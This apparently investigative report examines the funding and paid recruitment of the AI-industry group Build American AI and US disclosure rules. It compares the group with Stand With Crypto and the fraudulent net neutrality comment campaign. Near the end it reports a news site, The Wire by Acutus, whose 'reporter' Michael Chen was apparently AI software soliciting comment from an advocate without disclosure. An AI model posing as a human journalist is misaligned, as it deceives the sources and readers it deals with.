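Leamer said in defence that leading the world in AI is "deeply appealing to the American public as people learn more" about its benefits. On this view, people learn through advertising, and their interest is no less genuine because an ad prompted it. A new organisation starts with no members, and other ways of recruiting them also cost money, including door-knocking, stalls, mailings and staff to organise volunteers. Ads are cheaper, at about a dollar per name, but that does not make the people who sign up insincere. Some of the ads openly stated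 the group's opposition to state rules, and people still signed up.

Online petitions are also common among opponents of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president is Carson, called its petition against a ten-year ban on state AI laws a "grassroots campaign" and collected more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reported a larger count for the same cause. In ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption*, Carson said that a petition to House Democrats made people's "voice loud and clear". If a few clicks can make opponents' views heard, they can do the same for supporters, and Build American AI claimed at least eight times as many people as Common Sense Media.

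This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that petitions are fake or that paying for recruits is disreputable. It also opens Carson's use of "grassroots" to criticism, since an organisation with paid staff started his campaign too. But the two sides' numbers measure different things. All 60,000 signatures supported the same request, that the Senate let states enforce their AI laws, so a senator could tell what the signers wanted. Build American AI's half a million people answered ads about China, jobs, a national standard and state rules, and the group has not said how many of them asked Congress for preemption.

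## Who pays, who decides and what must be disclosed

Build American AI told Axios that its supporters were not donating, so other people paid for the ads that recruited them. The public can identify few of those funders because almost all of the nonprofit's traceable income comes from Leading the Future, which reports the transfers to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### The super PAC's accounts

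Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions for the group's first months, from 15 August to 31 December 2025, nearly all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million through one of the firm's companies. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million as individuals, and the AI company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000.

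On 9 October 2025, twenty days before Build American AI's public launch, the super PAC sent it a "donation" of $500,000. The filing lists only that amount, though an article by NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Washington, could be read as saying that the nonprofit received $5 million.

The super PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March shows another $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz. It also shows $3 million to a Florida committee, American Mission Florida, and nothing to Build American AI.

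| Period | Super PAC's total receipts | Sent to Think Big and American Mission | Sent to Build American AI | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | $50.3 million | $10 million | $0.5 million | $39.3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $25.2 million | $10 million | None | $51.1 million |
| April–June 2026 | About $0.3 million | $20 million | None reported | $31.5 million |

The last row combines two news reports. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, put the super PAC's total receipts up to 30 June at $75.8 million, barely above the March total. The transfers and closing balance come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). March's balance plus the receipts since then, minus the $20 million, almost exactly equals the cash that Axios reported, so the super PAC could not have made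 another large payment that quarter.

Leading the Future kept funding its affiliates after June. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page in the site's database of campaign money, shows that the Think Big committee had received $24.5 million from the super PAC by 14 October, including $4.5 million since the end of June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept, put the cash reported across the network at $34 million in late October.

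Smaller donors gave directly to the affiliates. The investor Ronald Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave American Mission $250,000. These gifts and those to Leading the Future total about $75.9 million from named donors. Citation Needed gives a total of $80.8 million, apparently because it counts $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when it reached Think Big.

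### The nonprofit's $50 million

At the end of August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million. Even if it had saved all of the super PAC's October donation, $49.5 million of the $50 million would have no publicly named source.

The true figure is probably higher, because the group had already paid for advertising. Leading the Future spent about $0.9 million on operating costs up to the end of March, for consultants, lawyers, insurance and an $89,000 poll. It therefore cannot have paid for the $10 million campaign for a federal AI law that the network announced in November 2025. Build American AI, the nonprofit, presumably did. If the campaign cost the announced amount, Build American AI had taken in at least $60 million by August, and less than 1% of that has a known source.

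The super PAC's donation was about as large as the spending on sign-up ads that Transformer found, but this is probably a coincidence. The nonprofit evidently had other income by November, and nobody outside the group can tell which donor's money paid for which ads.

The rest may have come from donors who gave directly to the nonprofit. Leading the Future had reportedly raised more than $125 million by February, about $49 million more than the named gifts to its super PACs. If the network's total included those direct gifts, the difference would account for nearly all of the cash the nonprofit held in August.

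Unpaid pledges could explain part of the gap instead. Fearn reports that the Brockmans had promised $50 million to the wider effort and had given half. If the network counted the other $25 million as money raised, about $24 million of the gap would remain unexplained. An OpenAI spokesperson said in June that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI, though they could have done so between then and the end of August.

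### Leamer's account and OpenAI's denials

Build American AI's director, Leamer, has described its funders in a way that the rest of the network rejects. On 3 May 2026 he texted Transformer that he was "funded by four separate entities" for the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say" and that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, "which funds my crew".

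Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, answered that neither the super PACs nor any affiliated nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

The filings support the denials to a limited extent, since they mention OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, much as people say that Andreessen Horowitz funds the network when the filings attribute the money to the firm's two founders. He also said that the conversations he was describing took place between the funders and his superiors.

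His texts still deserve some weight, because the director of a group should know roughly who funds it. But his description of the money doesn't match the filings either. He wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, yet the super PAC had sent the group only $500,000 by the end of March. Perhaps he meant the network's leaders, who could have asked donors to give to the nonprofit directly.

OpenAI's denial about the Brockmans can also be true even if some of their money reached the nonprofit. When Leading the Future made its October donation, about half the money it had received came from the couple. Because the gift legally came from the super PAC, a spokesperson could accurately say that the Brockmans had not given Build American AI anything.

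OpenAI had set out its general position on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), after a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC Leading the Future. The company said that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman's involvement with Leading the Future was personal. It also said that it neither directs the super PAC nor has "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it.

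The statement is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to say in public, but it does not mention Build American AI, and a denial of giving to super PACs does not cover a 501(c)(4). The spokesperson's later answer to Transformer did cover the group, as did Hunt's. Both answers are on the record, and a single document showing a payment would disprove them, so both organisations have a reason to be truthful.

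OpenAI's role in founding the network is harder to dismiss. Transformer reports that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. OpenAI confirms that he was consulted when the super PAC was being created and says he has no current involvement. People in AI policy circles also think he chose Vlasto to co-lead it. Neither organisation denied this when Transformer asked, though that does not confirm it. Lehane's advice still links the company to the network's creation in a way that its president's private activity alone would not.

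The network's later policy choices are weak evidence of donor influence. Its endorsements of the Illinois and New York laws brought it closer to OpenAI's position. American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both laws. If donors controlled policy in proportion to their gifts, the network should have sided with Andreessen Horowitz. But it endorsed the Illinois bill after the bill had passed, which did the firm little harm, and it could have been responding to public opinion rather than instructions from OpenAI.

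Employees' donations don't necessarily represent the company either. Fearn reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose Brockman's super PAC, Leading the Future. Nobody infers from this that OpenAI wants to defeat Leading the Future. But a company's president differs from a researcher because he helps decide what the company does and gains a great deal if its political allies succeed. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' gifts can pose a serious risk to their companies.

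OpenAI's June statement also said that groups campaigning on AI should be clear about their policies, honest about whom they represent, and "not use tactics like astroturfing". OpenAI named no offender and did not say whether recruiting supporters with ads counts as astroturfing. Build American AI falls short of the first request because it has not defined its national standard. Whether it is honest about whom it represents depends on whether that means the people on its list or its funders.

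### What a nonprofit has to disclose

US tax law lets a 501(c)(4) disclose its finances late and only in outline. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that such a group doesn't have to reveal how much it has raised and spent until it files its annual return with the Internal Revenue Service. For a group whose accounts follow the calendar year, the 2026 return is due in May 2027, and an extension can delay it until November. The $50 million that Build American AI held in August might therefore not appear in a public return for more than a year.

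The return lists total income and spending, and the five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. An advertising agency might be among them, but the return would not show that its ads collected names. Donors' names will not appear, and since 2020 the tax authorities have not required most groups of this type to report them even confidentially.

Election law requires more disclosure once a nonprofit spends money on candidates. The nonprofit must either report the ads it buys or give to a committee that reports the gift. In August, according to Axios, Build American AI launched a super PAC, Building the Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the committee had spent $2.51 million by 1 December, all of it supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The tracker's income figures stop at 30 September,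 when the committee had reported no income. If the nonprofit funded it, the filing will name Build American AI as the donor but not the people who gave to Build American AI.

Disclosure can also fail when committees report their spending. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, filed with the FEC in May. The complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spend their money. The Intercept later found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. These allegations concern suppliers rather than donors, but a supplier's name is often the best clue to what a committee bought. In Leading the Future's own accounts, about three-quarters of operating spending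 up to March went to one Nevada company, Prusik Partners, for services such as "strategy consulting".

The law treats the network's opponents the same way, and the public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because the company announced it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it goes to elections. Axios found that Public First Action sent nearly $10 million between April and June to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that spent heavily on Alex Bores. That money may have come from other donors or from a gift without the condition, but the filings don't show which.

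### Laws on appeals to the public

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who are paid to contact officials themselves. A group that only urges the public to call or write to Congress does not have to register under it, however much it spends. If Build American AI employed a lobbyist to visit Senate offices, it would have to report that work, but not what it paid to find the constituents whose letters the lobbyist mentioned.

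Congress considered changing this in 2007, when a Senate ethics bill would have made organisations and consultants report large payments for prompting the public to contact Congress. Senators voted 55 to 43 to remove the requirement. Opponents argued that it would burden citizens' groups for exercising their right to petition the government.

Some states do regulate such appeals. Washington State requires the sponsor of a grassroots lobbying campaign to register once its spending passes a low threshold. The sponsor must name the campaign's organisers and larger contributors and report its spending, including on advertising. New York's lobbying law also covers appeals that ask people to contact officials. Groups that spend more than $15,000 a year on lobbying there, and devote at least 3% of their total spending to it, must name donors who gave more than $2,500.

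Both laws concern decisions made within the state. If Build American AI had paid for ads asking New Yorkers to write to their legislators about the RAISE Act, it might have had to report the ads and some of its donors. New York's law would not cover an ad asking the same people to write to Congress about preemption. The data centre campaign is more likely to face such rules once it turns to state bills.

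### Which rule would have told a lawmaker about the ads

None of these rules would have revealed to a member of Congress in February 2026 that Build American AI had recruited its supporters with paid ads. The ad libraries came closest, since an aide who knew to look could have found the sign-up ads there in an afternoon. But a library entry is not attached to a constituent's letter, and it names the advertiser but not its donors. Google and Meta also built their libraries of issue ads mainly by choice, and federal law would not stop either company from closing its library or narrowing what it covers.

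The FEC filing came out on 30 January, more than three weeks before the group announced its 500,000 supporters. The aide could have learned from it that a super PAC funded by AI investors had given the nonprofit $500,000, which would have been a useful warning about whose interests the group served. But the filing does not show how the group found supporters.

A federal version of Washington's law would have helped more, because it would have put the organisers, main donors and advertising spending in one report. A lawmaker could then have compared the spending with the size of the supporter list. The report still would not have shown how many people signed up through an ad, heard about the group from a friend or later called a lawmaker's office.

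### Proposals for more disclosure and the case against them

Most reform proposals are about elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules, better enforcement of the requirement that outside spending be independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress have repeatedly introduced, would make groups that spend on campaigns name donors who gave $10,000 or more. The act might reveal who funds Building the Future, but it would do little about a letter to Congress that mentions no candidate.

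The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017, addresses the problem more directly. It would require large online platforms to keep public records of ads about national legislative issues as well as candidates, including each ad's views and cost. Google could then have to record an ad that said "Congress must act now" even if it named no officeholder. Researchers would have a more complete total for the sign-up ads, but they still would not know how many people signed up.

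The main objection to such laws is that the US Constitution protects the right to speak, associate and petition the government, sometimes anonymously. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights group, because exposure had put members at risk of violence and of losing their jobs. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a sister organisation of the group behind January's coalition letter on preemption, won a case against California, which had demanded the names of charities' major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but the Court found that the state had not tailored its demand closely enough to its purpose.

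The objection is strong when a law exposes ordinary members or small donors to an unpopular cause, but weaker for four people who have already given $12.5 million or more under their own names. The Court has also been more willing to allow disclosure requirements for lobbying and elections. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld an earlier lobbying law, which it read as covering pressure on Congress through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that opened the way to super PACs, upheld disclosure rules for election ads. Congress could probably require some reporting on paid appeals to the public if it wrote the law narrowly.

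The information missing in February was also less sensitive than a list of donors. Congress could require any group that cites a number of supporters to lawmakers to report what it spent on recruiting them, without naming its donors or the people who signed up. A threshold of $100,000 would exempt volunteers who buy a few Facebook ads and still cover Build American AI's campaign. The rule would apply equally to trade unions, environmental charities and opponents of preemption, some of which would also dislike it. A group could still avoid the rule by claiming "broad public demand" without giving a number, as Leamer did in November 2025.

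## Earlier campaigns that recruited or invented supporters

Other industries had cited counts of ordinary supporters to lawmakers long before Build American AI did. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase openly set up Stand With Crypto, which Transformer describes as the model for Build American AI's list. In 2017 broadband companies secretly paid for millions of comments to the Federal Communications Commission, which were sent in real people's names without their consent.

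### Stand With Crypto

Coinbase launched the Stand with Crypto Alliance, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, on 14 August 2023. According to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase launches Stand with Crypto Alliance*, people could sign up as members, contact their representative or mint an NFT (a digital collectible) on Coinbase's own network. The group's page showed 52,269 "advocates" on the first day.

By June 2024 the group claimed one million members. CryptoNewz (2024) reported that joining required only a quick online sign-up and that members could stay anonymous, though the group's chief strategist, Nick Carr, said the vast majority had given a physical address. A lawmaker who can't tell where a supporter lives has little reason to treat them as a constituent.

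Most of the growth came late. CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Backed Advocacy Group Enlists Crypto Masses, Raises $2M From 80,000* (2023) put participation at just over 100,000 at the end of October 2023, so the group must have added about 4,000 people a day over the next seven months. Build American AI averaged about the same before its February announcement. But Coinbase claimed more than 110 million verified users. Many were outside the United States, but Coinbase still had a large pool of people who already cared about its subject, while Build American AI had no customers to ask. It is unclear how much Coinbase spent on recruiting.

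By October 2023, members had used the group's website to make more than 16,000 calls and emails to Congress. Even if each came from a different person, at least five in six members had not used it to contact Congress. Build American AI has never published a comparable number. About 80,000 people had also donated a total of $2 million. Half of that came from Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and the other donors gave an average of about $12.50 each.

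The group also tried to make its members visible. Fortune (2024) described a rally in Hollywood, the day before the Super Tuesday primaries, that featured Armstrong and the rapper Nas. The group set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives, and it made at least four visits to the Capitol. It also gave candidates letter grades for their positions on crypto policy, which showed members whom to reward or punish and gave candidates a reason to find out what the group wanted.

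Kara Calvert, Coinbase's head of US policy, called all this a "grassroots, organic bottom-up effort" in Blockworks' *Coinbase launches nonprofit to advance crypto legislation*. But she also told CoinDesk (2023) that "Centralized lobbying is not going to get it done in Washington". She argued that lawmakers listen to people from their own districts, so Coinbase needed those people to speak. That is a sensible plan for a company, but it wasn't bottom-up, because it started in Coinbase's policy department, even if the people who joined were sincere.

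The group's claims about money were more misleading than its claims about members. Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, noticed that the group credited "crypto advocates" on its website with donating $87 million, while the donations it listed came to $1.18 million, including $1 million from one company, MoonPay. The claimed total later approached $180 million, and after White's reporting the group acknowledged on its website that $177.8 million had come from a handful of large crypto companies and their executives. White also found that the first quarterly filing from the group's own political action committee showed $13,690 from seven people, four of whom worked for Coinbase or Stand With Crypto.

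### Fairshake and Chris Lehane

Most of that corporate money went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, whose largest donors included Coinbase. Transformer says that Fairshake and Stand With Crypto were not formally connected but often worked in alignment. Lang (2026) reported in *Factbox-Which midterm candidates is the crypto industry backing?* that the industry spent $170 million on congressional candidates in 2024 and that many of them won. In 2025 Congress passed the Genius Act, which created rules for dollar-backed crypto tokens. By August 2026 the industry had put close to $200 million into the midterms while pressing for a broader law, the Clarity Act.

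The two organisations were useful to each other. Lawmakers who moved towards the industry's position because they feared Fairshake's advertising would not want to admit it, but they could point to constituents who had asked for the change. In Transformer's view, Stand With Crypto shifted attention from the demands of a few executives to the wishes of the "crypto voter", which made it harder for politicians to dismiss the industry without seeming to dismiss their own constituents.

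Transformer adds that people often credit this strategy to OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who says that Lehane effectively created Fairshake while at Coinbase and worked closely with Josh Vlasto, now co-leader of Leading the Future. Calvin opposes the AI network, but his account fits what is known of Lehane's advice on setting it up. The resemblance between the two networks is unlikely to be an accident. Build American AI had not copied everything, though. When it told Axios in February 2026 what its supporters did, it mentioned no grades or chapters.

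### Whether there was a "crypto voter"

The best-known evidence for a bloc of crypto voters came from the crypto industry. *October 2024 Public Opinion Poll* (2024), by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, reported that 5% of voters were single-issue crypto voters. The poll asked the 20% of respondents who had bought crypto whether that label fitted them, and a quarter said yes. CoinDesk's *Industry-Funded Polls Back Crypto Message* (2024) noted that the industry paid for such surveys to get policymakers' attention, but acknowledged that some voters seemed to feel strongly about crypto.

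Voters who call crypto a major election issue do not necessarily support it. White's *When did cryptocurrency policy become a voter issue?* examines an April 2024 Harris poll funded by the crypto company Digital Currency Group. Of the 252 people who called crypto a major issue for them in the election, 100 had a negative opinion of it. The pollsters did not ask respondents how they ranked crypto against other issues, or whether they would overlook a candidate's other positions because of it.

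A Politico poll before the 2026 midterms produced a much lower estimate. CryptoNewz's *Only 4% of US Voters Care About Crypto at the Ballot Box* reported that 4% of Americans said a candidate's crypto stance would affect their vote. Among the 19% who had traded digital assets, the share was only 7%, or 1.3% of the public. In a survey Coinbase commissioned that August, 36% of Americans said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the industry's main bill, according to *Crypto industry poll touts benefits of its top Hill priority* (Mueller, 2026).

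These results conflict less than they seem to. People can easily tell a pollster that they'd be more likely to support someone who backs a bill that sounds protective, but most who say so will still vote on the economy or their party. The Politico result is closer to what a candidate needs to know. Even 1.3% of voters could decide a very close race, but only if most of them leaned the same way and would switch parties over crypto.

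Transformer concluded that there had never been a significant group of crypto voters, but noted that journalists found this hard to report without adding that Stand With Crypto had numbers suggesting otherwise. Stand With Crypto could therefore be useful even without such a group of voters, because a member count can keep a claim in circulation without testing whether it is true.

### What the 52 million figure counts

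When Build American AI announced its list, Axios compared it with the crypto industry, reporting that the industry "said it mobilized 52 million people in 2023". That number is an estimate of how many Americans owned cryptocurrency. Coinbase commissioned an online survey of about 2,200 adults from the polling firm Morning Consult in February 2023, and 20% said they owned some. Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Survey* quotes Morning Consult's estimate that this share represented 52.3 million adults. Coinbase had the figure nearly six months before it launched Stand With Crypto, and then used it in a marketing campaign about the voting power of crypto owners.

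The figure also probably overstates the number of crypto owners. Moneyness' *Crypto adoption in America* (2023), a blog post by John Paul Koning, compares it with several larger surveys. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026) gives later figures, and Faverio's *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto* (2026) reports how many people have ever tried crypto.

| Survey | Period | What people reported | Share |
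|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for Coinbase | February 2023 | Owning crypto now | 20% |
| Federal Reserve payments survey | 2022 | Owning crypto | 9.6% |
| Nielsen household panel | End of 2022 | Household owning crypto | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | March 2023 | Owning crypto now | 11–12% |
| Federal Reserve household survey | 2023 | Buying, holding or using crypto that year | 7% |
| Federal Reserve household survey | 2025 | Buying, holding or using crypto that year | 10% |
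| Pew Research Center | January 2026 | Ever having used crypto | 19% |

Coinbase's estimate of current owners is about as high as Pew's later count of everyone who had ever used crypto, including people who had sold it years before. The 9.6% ownership rate in the Federal Reserve's payments survey implies about 25 million owners. Half of the owners in that survey held $312 or less, and Koning doubted that someone with a casual $50 bet on crypto would choose a candidate because of it.

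The closest figure to a count of people mobilised is Stand With Crypto's one million members, less than 2% of 52 million. It is unclear whether the industry or Axios confused owning crypto with campaigning for it. Build American AI's half a million names look less trivial beside one million than beside 52 million. Its leaders claimed nearly as many supporters after five months as Stand With Crypto did after almost ten.

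### The net neutrality comments

Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC adopted them in 2015 and in 2017 proposed repealing them. Federal agencies have to consider public comments before they change a rule, and this proposal drew more than 22 million.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of those comments were fake. According to Arbel's (2021) summary of the findings in *New York Attorney General*, the industry group Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments and half a million fake letters to Congress. Its internal documents described the aim as the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" for repeal, which would give the FCC's chair, Ajit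 Pai, "volume and intellectual cover".

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to attract real people with rewards such as gift cards and ask for permission to submit comments in their names. This plan did not obviously require fraud. If the companies had followed it, the campaign would have been paid and its supporters weakly committed, but it would probably have been legal.

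The lead generators fabricated people's consent. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX, a small Californian advertising firm. LCX said that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. Investigators found that none of them had, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records posted online, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. Fluent, a larger company responsible for about 4.8 million comments, "never asked a single person for their consent", according to the report, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*.

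The industry bought the names in a way that made cheating attractive. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023) states that a client paid one intermediary, Ifficient, for each lead. Under that arrangement, an intermediary earns as much for an invented name as for a real one, and inventing a name costs almost nothing. Each company in the chain could also say that it had relied on the company below it. A lawyer for Ralph Reed, the strategist who worked for Broadband for America, told BuzzFeed News that vendors had assured Reed's firm that they checked every name and address.

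Journalists had exposed part of the fraud two years before the attorney general's report. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* compared email addresses in the public comments with known data breaches. Of the addresses in the batch uploaded by Media Bridge, the consultancy that had hired LCX, 94% matched a single breach. The supposed opponents of net neutrality included a Democratic senator who supported it and a woman who had died more than a year earlier. Media Bridge denied fraud and argued that most Americans' details appear in breached databases, but no other large batch of comments came close to a 94% match.

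Broadband for America paid just under 50 cents per fake comment, and Media Bridge told clients on its website that a million dollars would probably bring them a million advocates. Build American AI's recorded ads also cost roughly a dollar per claimed supporter. Honest recruiters and forgers can charge similar amounts, so price would not have exposed the fake comments. A low price is only a reason to ask where the names came from.

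### The penalties

New York reached settlements in 2021 and 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) lists the fake responses attributed to each company and most of the penalties, and Tech Newsday gives Fluent's share.

| Company | Fake responses | Penalties | Penalty per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| React2Media and Opt-Intelligence | About 580,000 | About $0.7 million | About $1.20 |
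| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient | 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

The responses add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because some companies passed on names that others had supplied. Several of the companies had faked messages in other campaigns too, and the punishments in the last column were partly for those.

The broadband companies asked few questions about the campaign, which got them 8.5 million comments, and they paid none of the resulting penalties. The penalties total about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the campaign. Investigators found no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the report criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring several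 significant warning signs.

Some fake comments also supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million on the same side.

Probably none of this changed the outcome. The FCC had adopted the rules by three votes to two along party lines, and it repealed them by the same kind of vote in December 2017. The campaigns may have done more damage to officials' trust in real letters. In 2018 Gary Simrill, the Republican majority leader in South Carolina's House, received a form letter about an energy merger in a close friend's name. He phoned the friend and learned that he hadn't sent it. LCX and Media Bridge had worked on that campaign too. "It poisoned the well," Simrill told BuzzFeed News, because he now wondered whether each email came from someone who really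 needed something.

### How Build American AI compares

No evidence found so far shows that Build American AI's list includes invented people or real people added without their consent, which is a sharp difference from the net neutrality campaign. On other questions about supporter lists, Build American AI falls between the two earlier cases.

| | Stand With Crypto | Net neutrality repeal campaign | Build American AI |
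|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Coinbase created it, and its chief executive was an early donor | Mainly three large broadband companies | Leading the Future and donors whose names are not public |
| Are the people real? | Probably, though some are anonymous | Many names were real, but the consent was false | Apparently, though nobody outside has checked the list |
| Did they understand and agree? | They knew they were supporting crypto, if not always which law | No | Some did, but many ads were vague |
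| Did they act? | Some called, wrote, donated and attended events | No | The group says so but gives no totals |
| Was the sponsor open? | Yes about Coinbase, but misleading about donations | No | Yes about Leading the Future, but not about most donors |

Stand With Crypto compares best on whether supporters agreed with the campaign they joined. A person who joins a group with that name at least knows which industry they are helping, which is much less clear from the name Build American AI. They could still disagree with the industry about the law, since nearly half of the voters with a positive view of crypto in the Harris poll wanted the industry overhauled.

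The risk of false names depends on what a group pays for. Build American AI pays Google and Meta to show people ads, and viewers fill in the sign-up form themselves. Bots or pranksters might submit false details, but the platforms don't earn a fee for each name. If the group bought some of its list from vendors that charge per name, those vendors would have the same incentive to invent names as Broadband for America's did, and the group would need to check that the people listed had agreed.

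Outsiders could examine the FCC comments because the agency published them. Build American AI's list and its supporters' letters to Congress are private, so the offices that receive the letters could check them most easily. An aide could phone 100 randomly chosen senders. If 5% of the letters were forged and everyone answered, the aide would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one forgery.

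### The limits of comparing cases

Neither earlier campaign shows what happened inside Build American AI. Given Lehane's and Vlasto's histories, the AI network probably borrowed from the crypto industry, but those histories don show how many supporters are sincere. The frauds of 2017 prove that lead generators can fabricate half a million names. That is a reason to check a list of that size, but it isn't evidence that anyone fabricated this one.

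The two campaigns are also poor guides to what usually happens. Stand With Crypto attracted attention because its industry won, and the net neutrality comments because the fraud was enormous. Journalists have had much less to write about in campaigns that openly bought ads, recruited real people and achieved little. New York's investigators found fraud in nearly all the other advocacy campaigns they examined, but those campaigns had used companies already under suspicion.

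These cases also can't isolate the effect of a supporter list. Congress passed the Genius Act under a president who favoured the crypto industry, and after the industry had spent $170 million on elections. Lawmakers might have voted the same way if Stand With Crypto had never recruited anyone. Experiments that vary what lawmakers hear from constituents are better for measuring that effect.

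## Paid and disguised advocacy elsewhere in the AI debate

In 2026, journalists and campaigners exposed several other questionable campaigns about AI, some of them run by Build American AI's own contractors. The word "astroturfing" covers three different practices in these cases. A sponsor can pay to recruit real people, as Build American AI did with its sign-up ads, and those people may mean what they sign. It can pay real people to speak, in which case the audience needs to know about the payment to judge what they say. Or it can invent the speakers, in which case perhaps nobody holds the opinions expressed. Evidence that a group has used one of these practices is not evidence that it has used the others.

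### Influencers paid to talk about China

In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 offered social media influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to promote Build American AI's message about China. One of the people it approached was Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about the offer in WIRED. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project that is critical of the campaign, quotes her story at length.

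An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". Build American AI supplied sample lines in which a parent worries that China could get their children's data and take American jobs. The group's sign-up ads had also used the themes of China and jobs.

Two influencers who make videos about family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, posted similar messages in early April. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. Their followers might easily have guessed that it was a software company, especially as one video was about using AI to stay organised.

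The evidence linking the campaign to Build American AI is strong. The agency named its client, the group had written a briefing document for creators, and several other creators told WIRED about similar offers. Transformer adds that, according to Lorenz, the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future. Other coverage, including IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, relied on WIRED, so it is not independent confirmation. Build American AI does not appear to have denied running the campaign.

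According to the briefing document, the group had begun with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and male lifestyle influencers. These creators' audiences might distrust a message from a super PAC funded by technology investors. That gives the sponsor a reason to use someone they already know, and makes it more serious that the label doesn't name the sponsor.

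It is unclear how many videos the group bought, but the $500,000 to $600,000 it spent on recorded sign-up ads would have paid for 100 to 120 at the reported price. The influencers may have believed everything they said, since many Americans want their country to lead in AI. But followers will probably give that opinion more weight if they think a parent volunteered it than if they know an industry group suggested the wording and paid for the video.

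### The Wire by Acutus

Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Michael Chen, a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, was almost certainly software. The news site had launched in December 2025. In April 2026 Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for comment on an article about an AI bill in Tennessee, and offered only a written interview.

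Tyler Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. He ran all 94 articles on the site through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It rated 69% of them as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the other three articles as human-written. Pangram's developer says the program almost never mistakes human writing for AI, but the articles rated partly AI-generated could include some that a person wrote and then tidied up with AI.

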